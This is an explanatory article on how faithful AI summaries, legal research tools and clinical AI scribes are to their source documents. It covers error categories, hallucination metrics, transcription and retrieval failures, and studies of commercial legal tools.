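# How faithful AI systems are to a user's own documents in law and medicine

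## What does it mean for an AI system to be faithful to a document?

An AI system is faithful to a document when the text it produces from the document matches it, with no additions, distortions or omissions that matter. The source can also be a recording or a patient's record. Lawyers and clinicians care about faithfulness because they act on the output, often without going back to the source. Testing for faithfulness requires only comparing the output with the source.

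Three situations cover most of the professional use. In the first, a lawyer uploads a contract or case file and asks for a summary, having chosen the source and with it still at hand. In the second, a legal research tool takes a question, searches a database of cases and statutes, chooses the sources, and writes an answer with citations. In the third, software called an AI scribe records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to sign. The source for that note is a conversation, which the clinician remembers for a while and most later readers of the note never heard.

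### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. It writes one fragment at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the user's question, any document supplied with it, and the answer so far. So when a model summarizes a lease, both that lease and the leases in its training data strongly influence the wording, and a reader can't tell from the finished sentence alone which of them a phrase came from.

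*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial legal research tools, describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a two-step process. The system first selects a handful of relevant documents from a large collection, then passes them to the language model with the question. The paper likens this to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. For example, a model on its own may produce a realistic-sounding year when asked when the Supreme Court decided an obscure case, while a RAG system looks the case up and gives the model the date.

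Errors can enter at either step. When the same researchers asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research assistant, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case with a real citation, but another judge had written the opinion.

### Faithfulness and correctness

Faithfulness is different from correctness, which is whether the output is true of the world or of the law, regardless of what the source contains. An output can have either property without the other.

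If a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy that the patient has never had, a summary that repeats the allergy is faithful but incorrect. The legal equivalent is an accurate report of an opinion that no longer reflects the law. Magesh and colleagues found an example in Lexis+ AI, which gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current standard for abortion restrictions, relying on a later case's description of *Casey*. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, but the later case is real and still stands, so a lawyer who compared the answer only with the cited opinion would probably have accepted it.

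Suppose a summary of a referral letter says the patient has type 2 diabetes. The patient does have diabetes, but the letter never mentions it. The statement is correct but unfaithful, and it can still mislead, because a reader will take it as evidence that the referring doctor wrote about the diabetes and therefore knew of it. In a summary of a witness statement, adding a fact the witness never mentioned would be wrong even if the fact were true, because the summary would attribute it to the witness.

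People use the word "hallucination" for both unfaithful and incorrect answers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term first meant text not grounded in the input and later came to include anything false about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) labels the two senses "faithfulness" and "factuality" hallucinations. Vendors have used the word even more loosely. According to Magesh and colleagues, one Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve it for invented cases and statutes, while another applied it to any plausible but false response. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or if it cites a source that does not support it, so their figures combine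 correctness and faithfulness. Readers therefore need to know which definition a study used to interpret its hallucination rate.

### Four kinds of error

Most careful studies start by breaking the output into claims, the smallest statements that a reader can check individually against the source.

An unsupported claim is one that the source neither states nor implies. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and collected the errors. In one consultation, the patient's name was inaudible on the recording, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

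A contradicted claim is one that the source shows to be wrong. In another of the consultations, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note gave the dose as 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the maximum the clinician stated.

An omission is something important in the source that the output leaves out. One scribe's note included all the advice that followed from a diagnosis of gastroenteritis but left out the diagnosis. *HAD* (2025), a general taxonomy of hallucinations for training detection models, lists the same three errors as contradiction, baseless information and omission.

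A misgrounded answer cites a real source that does not support what the answer asserts. The concept belongs mostly to legal research, where a proposition carries little weight without an authority to support it. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, instead of *Obergefell v. Hodges*. They regard such errors as potentially more dangerous than invented cases. A search for the case name exposes an invented case, but a lawyer can catch a misgrounded citation only by reading the case and comparing it with the proposition. In computer science, an answer usually counts as grounded if it matches the passages the search returned. Magesh and colleagues also require those passages to be the governing law.

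### A worked example

A lease allows the tenant to terminate "on 90 days' notice, at any time after 1 March 2027, on payment of two months' rent". An AI system summarises this as "the tenant may terminate, on 60 days' notice, after 1 March 2027, by recorded post". The summary contains four claims.

| Claim in the summary | What the lease provides | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant may terminate | The same | Supported |
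| On 60 days' notice | 90 days' notice | Contradicted |
| After 1 March 2027 | The same | Supported |
| By recorded post | Nothing about the method of service | Unsupported |

Three error rates are in common use, and they give three different accounts of this one sentence:

- The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are unsupported or contradicted. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 50%.
- The strict rate counts contradicted claims only: 1 out of 4, or 25%.
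- The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. There is one answer and it has such a claim, so the rate is 100%.

None of the three rates reflects the summary's omission of the payment of two months' rent, because they all start from the claims the summary does make. If the two bad claims were deleted, the summary would read "the tenant may terminate after 1 March 2027", and all three rates would fall to zero. But a tenant who relied on it wouldn't know the notice period or the payment required.

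Counting omissions means starting from the document and checking whether the summary includes each of its points. The clause has four elements (the right to terminate, the notice period, the date and the payment), and the original summary leaves out one of them, so its omission rate is 25%. *OmitEHR* (2026) applies this method to hospital records. It splits all the notes from a patient's stay into sentences and checks how each one relates to the summary. Someone must then decide which omissions matter, because a summary is supposed to leave things out.

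The claim-level rate also depends on how finely the text is divided. If "the tenant may terminate after 1 March 2027" counts as a single claim, the same summary has three claims, two of them bad, for a rate of 67%. Studies differ in how finely they divide text, and the choice can change the count considerably. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) got 4,182 units when it divided a set of hospital summaries into sentences and 9,108 when it divided the same summaries into single-fact claims.

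The gap between the claim-level and answer-level rates widens with the length of the answer. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, analysed eight RAG systems, one of which paired a keyword search with OpenAI's GPT-5. On 149 questions about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, this system had a claim-level rate of 1.5% and an answer-level rate of 20.1%. Its answers contained about 18 claims each. If every claim had an independent 1.5% chance of error, 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%, of answers would contain at least one error, so the two rates describe much the same performance. Of the 149 answers, 119 had no bad claims, 15 had exactly one and 15 had more than one. A vendor could truthfully advertise the claim-level rate, but the answer-level rate seems more useful to a lawyer deciding whether to check an answer.

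A faithfulness score also depends on what counts as the source. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), by the same team, gives the underlying formula, which counts a claim as hallucinated when neither the expert-validated reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. The reference answer alone supported only 49.6% of the GPT-5 system's claims on the Regulation, and the retrieved text supported nearly all the rest. Some of those extra claims were presumably true but absent from a shorter reference answer. Still, the 1.5% hallucination rate measures faithfulness to the combined material and is little guide to whether the answers were right.

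The strict rates in these studies need more caution. On questions about Luxembourg's civil code, the GPT-5 system's strict rate (6.1%) is higher than its ordinary claim-level rate (1.2%). The strict rate counts only contradicted claims, and the ordinary rate includes those claims too, so the strict rate cannot be higher if both are measured on the same basis. The two figures must therefore rest on different comparisons, and readers should not subtract one from the other.

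### How people and models label claims

Human raters or a second language model assign the labels, using the claim, the source and a set of instructions. Unsupported and contradicted claims are harder to separate in practice than by definition. Chung and colleagues used three labels: supported, not supported and not addressed. Their software sorted 30 claims from one AI-written hospital summary into 27 supported, two not supported and one not addressed. The nursing notes contradicted one of the "not supported" claims, which was that doctors had intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock. The notes recorded intubation for a procedure. The other "not supported" claim was a history of cardiomyopathy that the retrieved notes did not mention, but they also did not mention the vomiting in the "not addressed" claim.

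Clinicians also find it hard to judge whether a document supports a statement. Three clinicians labelled each of the study's 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours. On single-fact claims from AI-written summaries, they agreed 88.5% of the time, but this fell to 34.0% where at least one of them had chosen "not supported". Some fall is inevitable, because this subset excludes every claim that all three considered supported. If the figure averages agreement over pairs of clinicians, a two-to-one split would give 33%. The result still suggests that the typical alleged error in that study was a claim that one clinician considered unsupported and the other two did not.

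Detailed written instructions are part of the remedy. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tells its second model to judge only against the reference and to ignore medical plausibility, so that a finding missing from the reference is not marked as supported just because it is likely. The paper also treats certainty as part of the claim. If the reference says pneumonia is possible and the note states it as fact, the claim counts as contradicted.

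The hardest instruction to write is how to treat inference. For example, a patient describes burning upper abdominal pain and antacid use, and the note lists a likely peptic ulcer that nobody mentioned. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research team of the documentation vendor Augnito, argues that this is ordinary clinical reasoning and should count as supported. When a model checked AI-written notes from 100 consultations under a literal instruction, it found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. With an instruction that accepted reasonable inference, the rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. The second set-up also had a medical knowledge base and looked for evidence across all sections of the note's facts, so the change of definition does not account for the whole drop. Augnito has an obvious interest in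 the lower number, but its argument still has force because clinicians do write this way. The counter-argument is that a diagnosis the doctor never voiced is exactly what the doctor should notice before signing, and counting it as supported gives no prompt to look.

Fox and colleagues isolated the effect of the instruction more cleanly by having the same model review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 scribe notes twice, with the same evidence each time. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates when told to reject any whose rejection was at all defensible, and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error was 27.8% under the first instruction and 96.5% under the second. They decline to call either figure the true rate, which seems right. To compare two products, a reader needs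 error rates measured under the same rule.

### Why severity needs its own scale

The claim-level rate measures how frequent errors are but not how serious they are, so it counts the lease summary's two unfaithful claims equally. A tenant who believes the claim about recorded post makes an unnecessary trip to the post office, while one who believes the claim about 60 days may serve notice too late and stay bound to the lease.

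Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, a vendor-affiliated study, recorded both unsupported statements and omissions. Two doctors checked every sentence of 450 AI-drafted notes against the consultation transcripts, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Across 18 versions of the prompts and workflow, 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support, and the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). These percentages have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. Of the unsupported sentences, 44% were major errors, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 major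 errors, compared with 84 for unsupported sentences.

Severity grades are judgements, and they are unstable unless the graders share a written standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had pairs of language models grade the importance of clinical details. Agreement was 0.18 without a rubric and 0.66 with one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second test also used different models and a larger set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. Their rubric has three grades: critical, for an error that would plausibly change clinical action or safety; supporting, for one that makes the record worse without changing what happens next; and peripheral, for one with no plausible consequence.

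### Who answers for the text

Both professions hold the person who signs a text responsible for it. Magesh and colleagues refer to lawyers' "ultimate duty of supervision" over their work product and count more than 25 US federal judges who, by May 2024, had ordered attorneys to disclose or limit their use of AI. In medicine, Fox and colleagues write that AI scribes come with the reassurance that a clinician signs every note.

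This rule is practical because the person who signs is usually the last one who can compare the output with its source. A judge receives the brief without the research session behind it, and the next doctor reads the note without having heard the consultation. Two of the three scribes in the *One note in three* study wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. The clinician on the call would know that no examination happened, but a colleague who read the record a month later would have no reason to doubt the note.

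## Where do errors enter between the document and the answer?

A document can pass through five steps before an answer based on it reaches the user. The system turns the page or recording into text, cuts the text into passages, searches for passages relevant to the question, writes an answer from them, and adds citations. Few products use all five steps. An AI scribe usually has nothing to search, and a chatbot that receives one short contract as a text file goes straight to writing. But each step works mainly from the output of the one before, so an early error often reaches the user in fluent prose that gives no sign of it.

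### Turning pages and speech into text

Errors can enter when character recognition converts a scanned contract or letter into text. It can turn "3 months" into "8 months", lose a handwritten amendment in the margin, or read straight across a two-column table. A user who still has the scan can find such an error only by comparing the text with it, since "8 months" is a plausible notice period.

Speech is harder to check than written documents. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of an AI scribe. Speech recognition software transcribes the conversation and labels the speakers, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. If the software attributes a patient's words to the clinician, a complaint can appear in the note as an examination finding. This is more likely when more people speak, and in India relatives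 often speak for the patient.

Meijer and de Jong (2026) report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that the scribe built into the Epic records system at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital, deletes the audio a week after producing the note. The two cardiologists saw the stomach drug pantoprazole transcribed as the Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol transcribed as a statement that the patient was having no fun.

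Errors can enter when speech is transcribed, and some are hard to spot because they look plausible. In *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025) had narrators read out 200 dental records and ran the audio through ten speech recognition systems. Some errors were absurd, such as "broccoli" for "buccally" (towards the cheek), but others were plausible, such as "upper left canine" for "upper right canine", which identifies the wrong tooth. The share of transcripts with at least one plausible, clinically significant error ranged from 2% to 66%, depending on the system and the background noise. The system with the best result used a language model to correct the transcript. O'Kane and colleagues warn that the polished text may also lead clinicians to trust it too much.

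Speech recognisers sometimes write words that nobody spoke. In the same test, an older version of OpenAI's Whisper invented words in 57 of the 200 records, one other product did so once, and the remaining eight never did. Some of the invented text was obviously left over from online video, such as thanks for watching. Other additions were believable remarks about fillings and missing teeth.

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, trace hallucinations in speech recognition to a point where the audio stops guiding the transcript adequately. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because when they disrupted the relevant stage in two recognisers, they got garbled or repetitive text, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent invention.

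How often transcription software invents text depends heavily on the audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites earlier findings that about 1% of Whisper transcripts contained unsupported content, and that a later version produced text for 40.3% of clips with no speech in them. Long pauses raised the rate, which matters for medical consultations because people fall silent during an examination. Newer designs that build speech into a language model have the same weakness. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports low rates for two such models on parliamentary speech but up to 20% on noisy phone calls.

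Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, found that all seven speech recognisers they tested on real business calls invented text, in 21% to 44% of clips depending on the recogniser. They chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these are not everyday rates. On average, the ten phrases a recogniser invented most often, such as "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of its inventions. But a language model graded more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as severely distorting the meaning.

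The word error rate, the standard measure of transcription, misses much of this because it weights every word equally, so losing "don't" counts the same as losing "um". Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations and passed each version through the same recogniser and language model. Steady background noise raised the word error rate by 0.71 percentage points and nearly doubled the share of outputs that a second model graded unsafe. In their examples, two hours of pain became two days, and a patient who denied seeing a circular rash became one who saw it.

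*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* compares notes that a language model wrote from different transcripts of the same 327 samples. An automatic check found invented content in 8.6% of notes based on human transcripts, 20% of those based on off-the-shelf speech recognition, and 8.0% of those based on a recogniser tuned for the task. So with off-the-shelf speech recognition, transcription errors probably accounted for more than half of the affected notes, and the language model would have produced the rest even from a good transcript.

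An AI scribe can also reproduce someone else's error. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Medical students acted them out, and the researchers played the recordings to two unnamed commercial scribes in August 2025. The first scribe carried 11 of the errors (55%) into its notes, and the second carried 12 (60%). Of the ten errors in interpreting what patients said, the first scribe reproduced eight and the second reproduced all ten. Of the ten in interpreting what clinicians said, the first reproduced three and the second reproduced two.

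The recordings contained the original words as well as the mistranslation, so the scribes could correct the interpreter's errors, and sometimes they did. When the interpreter left out a mention of wheezing, one scribe recorded it anyway. In another scene, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied black stools. A clinician who spoke no Spanish would have had no reason to question the notes, having asked about both symptoms and heard "no".

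Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as carried-over errors. Without them, the rates fall to 45% and 55%. Twenty scripted errors are too few to rank the two products but enough to show that a scribe offers little protection against a bad interpreter.

Finally, some facts never reach the audio recording. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, filmed pharmacists taking 100 simulated medication histories and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write them up. Gemini got 98% of the details right from video and 81% from audio alone. For the strength and form of each medicine, the figures were 97% and 28%, largely because that information was on the packaging and often not said aloud. The researchers had tuned their instructions for video, so Gemini might do somewhat better on audio with instructions tuned for audio. Many of the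 audio-only notes would pass a check against the audio, because the missing facts were never in it.

### Cutting the text into passages

Systems usually cut a long document into short passages before searching it. In their benchmark paper, Das and colleagues cut the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code into passages of 600 tokens, or word fragments, roughly 450 English words. Neighbouring passages shared 120 tokens, so that a sentence at a boundary would usually appear whole in one of them.

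Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, explain that a model given isolated paragraphs can't see where they stood in the document or what surrounded them, and that the author, date and section headings are usually missing. Clause 14 of a contract might refer to "the Notice Period", a term defined in clause 1. A line from a patient's record might give a dose without the date that shows the dose is two years old.

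Splitting a document into fixed-length passages can also group unrelated provisions together. Articles in the civil code are short, so one passage often spans several. Only 24% to 35% of the passages retrieved from the code supported any part of the reference answer, compared with 54% to 77% for the GDPR. Users rarely see where the document was split, and a passage still reads as complete when its definition or exception is missing.

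### Finding the right passages

The search takes the question and returns a small set of passages, ten in the Das benchmark. There are two common methods. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the question's.

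Neither keyword search nor embedding search measures legal relevance. A clause on termination for breach and a clause on termination for convenience share most of their vocabulary, so a question about one tends to retrieve both. For questions about the GDPR, the passages from keyword search covered 82% to 86% of the claims in the reference answers, while those from embedding search covered only 65% to 67%. Das and colleagues suggest that embedding search is better at finding related text than at finding the text that governs the question. Exact terms matter a lot in law, which would favour keyword search.

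A search can also return superseded law, because an overruled opinion contains the same words as before and matches a question just as well. Legal databases have citators, services that show whether a case or statute is still good law, but a search over a firm's own files has no such service unless someone builds one. That search can return an old draft that matches the signed contract almost word for word. In either case the user sees a real document and has to check its status separately. Only three questions in the Das benchmark depend on time or jurisdiction, too few to analyse, so its error rates don't measure this risk.

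Missing passages are probably the hardest failure to notice. Suppose a question needs three passages, and the search has an independent 80% chance of finding each. It will find at least one 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³) but all three only 51% of the time (0.8³). Banerjee and colleagues tested questions that needed two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. They found that search retrieved some relevant passage far more reliably than all of them, and that this limited the results more than the models' reading did. However, the reading test was easier, because the models received all the right articles plus 20 others, while the search had to cover the whole collection. For a lawyer, the result might be an answer that states the rule and cites it properly but omits the exception.

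### Eight legal systems on the same questions

Das and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on how search and writing combine. They paired each of the two search methods, BM25 (keywords) and E5 (embeddings), with each of four language models. The resulting eight systems each answered 317 questions, 149 on the GDPR in English and 168 on the civil code in French. The table gives each system's claim-level and answer-level rates.

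| System | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4o | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
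| E5 + GPT-4o | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |

Answer-level error rates ranged from 8.3% for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code to 48.3% for Llama with embedding search on the GDPR. Both the model and the search method matter. GPT-5's claim-level error rate on the GDPR rose from 1.5% to 5.6% when embedding search replaced keyword search.

The two worst claim-level rates came from Llama and Mixtral with keyword search on the civil code, but these two smaller models may have been working from worse passages. The search covered about 65% of the reference claims in their runs and about 91% in the GPT-4o and GPT-5 runs. Because the search happens before the model writes anything, it should return the same passages whichever model reads them, so something else apparently differed between the runs.

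With keyword search, GPT-5's errors on the GDPR were spread across its answers about as evenly as independent errors would be, but Llama's errors on the civil code were concentrated in fewer answers. Llama averaged 6.1 claims per answer, with errors in 17.9% of claims. If those errors were independent, 70% of answers would contain at least one, but only 45.8% did. This would be expected if a failed search left the model to write most of an answer from memory, although differences in answer length could also explain some of the concentration.

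The benchmark has other weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which may favour models from the same family. Software assigned the labels, and when the team tested it against a legal expert's labels, the software found only one of seven contradictions on the GDPR.

Das and colleagues therefore ran six of the systems, leaving out Mixtral, on 142 questions written by a legal expert. Answer-level rates now ranged from 4.2% to 42.3%. They conclude that their findings also hold for these questions. This seems right for Llama, which again did worst, but less so for the top systems. The rate for GPT-5 with keyword search rose from 8.3% to 33.8% on the civil code, and GPT-4o with embedding search had the lowest rate on both laws.

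Most of these models are old. Mixtral 8x7B dates from 2023, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o from 2024, and GPT-5 from August 2025. The table is therefore better evidence of how such systems fail than of how often products on sale in late 2026 fail.

### Writing the answer

At the writing step, the model writes an answer from the question and the selected text, but its training also influences the answer. This is useful when the passages contain little relevant information and the model happens to know the answer. In the GPT-5 system with embedding search, 8.6% of claims matched the reference answer but had no support in the retrieved GDPR passages, and another 5.6% had neither. Both kinds presumably came from training or from the model's inference. They look the same to a user, who would have to check each claim against the passages.

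The more serious case is a source that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues planted statements that contradicted general knowledge in long texts, then asked models to answer from the text and cite the supporting lines. The conflict widened the gap between how often answers were correct and how often they were both correct and properly cited. They tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem isn't limited to older systems. It is a particular worry for contracts, because the clauses that depart from the usual wording are often the ones the parties fought over.

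#### Long inputs

Many current models can take in a whole case file, so it doesn't have to be cut up and searched. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works at 512,000 tokens, or roughly 380,000 words, with models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models were close to perfect at finding a fact stated in the text. They did much worse when the answer depended on following a series of changes, such as orders that traders placed and then cancelled. On three of these tasks, they were often no better than a naive baseline.

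None of the tasks was legal or medical, but lawyers and doctors often need this kind of tracking. If a lease has been amended five times, the current rent may not appear in any single document, and a patient's current dose depends on every change since the first prescription. The researchers told the models not to use code, so a product that can run its own calculations might do better.

Fox and colleagues confirmed errors in about one in three notes from commercial AI scribes. In one consultation they describe, the clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, but two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received. One consultation can't establish how often this happens, but the failure did not fit any category in the published lists of scribe errors.

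Models can make more errors well before an input reaches 512,000 tokens. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports falling accuracy for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 as inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, or about 12,000 words. Accuracy was lowest when the relevant sentence was near the middle. This contrasts with the near-perfect fact-finding in *LEAPS*, but the models were different, and one of the tests, NoLiMa, avoids questions that share wording with the evidence. The strongest models are probably reliable at looking up a stated fact and less reliable at recognising that a differently worded clause answers the question. In either case, the answer doesn't show which pages the model used.

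#### False premises

Sometimes the error is in the question. Das and colleagues asked AI systems how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR doesn't require this, but many of the systems answered as though it did.

The design of these systems makes it easy for them to answer a question as if its false premise were true. The question's wording steers the search, which returns genuine passages about assessments and safeguards. Laws seldom list what they do not require, so those passages don't contradict the premise. The model then has to detect that the supposed requirement is missing, even though a "how" question most naturally leads to an explanation.

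The benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions. GPT-5 with keyword search produced no unsupported claims on any of them, while Mixtral with keyword search produced at least one in all five of its answers on the civil code. The expert's questions include many more false premises, and GPT-5 did much worse on them. Between 23% and 39% of its answers contained an unsupported claim, depending on the law and the search method. GPT-4o with embedding search did best, at 11.5% on the GDPR and 6.5% on the civil code.

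On the GDPR, all six systems did worse on the expert's false-premise questions than on general research questions, as did four of the six on the civil code. These rates are an imperfect measure of the problem, because an answer can reject the premise and still contain an unsupported claim elsewhere. A false premise is especially hard for users to catch because they already believe it and the answer appears to confirm it.

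### Attaching citations

In the last step, the system takes an answer and a set of sources and adds references to the answer. Some systems look for support only after writing the answer, although readers tend to assume that the system found the source first and wrote the sentence from it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that this can happen even when the model has the sources from the start. They distinguish between whether the cited document supports the statement and whether the model relied on that document. They call a citation "faithful" only if both are true, which is narrower than the usual sense of text matching its source. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document that agrees and cites it, the citation is correct but misrepresents where the answer came from. If the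 model instead cites a document on Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is wrong.

To test for this, they asked Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer with citations, to answer real search questions from Wikipedia passages. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it, without any supporting facts, to the end of another passage. Then they asked the question again. A model using the passages for their content should have ignored the bare phrase.

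When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was chosen at random, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. So the model often seemed to be matching words to sources after it had formed the answer. Cohere's recommended procedure may encourage this, since the model first writes the answer without citations and then writes it again with them.

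The 57% comes from passages that the researchers had altered to provoke bad citations, so it does not mean that 57% of ordinary citations are bad. The test covers only one model, from 2024, and can't fully establish whether the model answered from memory or read the documents properly and then matched citations carelessly. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that confirming their interpretation would require examining the model's internal states.

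For a lawyer, whether the source supports the proposition matters more than whether the model relied on it. A citation chosen by matching words will probably pass a quick check even if the source doesn't support the proposition, because the link works and the expected phrase is on the page. These misgrounded answers contribute to the 17% to 33% error rates that Magesh and colleagues found in commercial legal research tools.

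Citations can also be incomplete. When an answer depended on two separate lines of a long text, the models that Banerjee and colleagues tested sometimes cited only part of the evidence. A lawyer who followed such a citation might find the general rule there but would not be directed to the definition on which the conclusion also depended.

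## How often do legal research tools misstate the sources they cite?

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues reported that between 17% and 33% of the answers from three commercial legal research tools in spring 2024 contained a false statement or a citation that did not support the answer. These rates include wrong answers as well as those with unsupportive citations, so they give a rough upper limit on how often the tools misstated their sources.

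### How the study worked

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions on US law and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024. Registering the questions before the test kept them from picking ones the tools answered badly. With one exception, they had not tried any of the questions on the tools beforehand. Twenty questions came from an existing legal benchmark and 20 from a bar exam course, and the researchers wrote or adapted the other 162.

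| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Did a state court decide a prisoner's federal claim "on the merits" if its reasons never mention federal law? |
| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case holding that a pedestrian who blocks the sun from solar panels commits theft. |
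| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*? |

Lexis+ AI searched LexisNexis's collection of cases, statutes and commentary. The study also tested two products from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched Westlaw's cases and statutes and appeared to run on OpenAI's GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI searched only practice guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the questions to GPT-4 itself, without giving it any documents to search. They ran Westlaw's tool between 23 and 27 May 2024 and the other three systems between 22 March and 22 April.

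The researchers read every answer and gave it one of three labels:

- An accurate answer is correct, and its citations support its key propositions.
- An incomplete answer is either a refusal or a correct answer that cites nothing for its key propositions.
- A hallucinated answer contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support a key proposition.

The rates are calculated per answer. A partial answer counts as correct if everything in it is right, even if it leaves out an exception the lawyer needed.

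Three people did the initial labelling. A fourth, using only the written criteria, relabelled 48 answers and chose the same label for 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.77 out of a maximum of 1. This is good agreement for legal judgements of this kind, but a second reader would still have labelled about one answer in seven differently.

### The rates

The table gives the share of answers with each label. The study shows its GPT-4 results only in a chart, so the GPT-4 row uses figures read from that chart in *Trust But Verify*, a newsletter guide for lawyers. The last column leaves out incomplete answers and gives the share of the rest that were hallucinated.

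| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no search | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% mainly because it left more questions unanswered. When it did give a full answer, it was about as likely to be wrong as GPT-4, and Westlaw's tool was nearly as likely to be. Magesh and colleagues found that neither of these Thomson Reuters products was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 when it responded, while Lexis+ AI did significantly better than both.

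GPT-4's 43% is a poor guide to what a lawyer would get from a chatbot today. The researchers reasonably wanted answers comparable with those of the legal tools, so they told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. But it had to answer from memory, so these instructions probably pushed it towards confident citations it couldn't check.

Westlaw's hallucination rate was higher than Lexis+ AI's partly because its answers were longer. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more statements that could be false. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same chance of error per word, about 31% of its full answers would have contained a hallucination, instead of 21%. Westlaw's figure was 44%, so by this rough calculation length accounts for a little under half of the difference.

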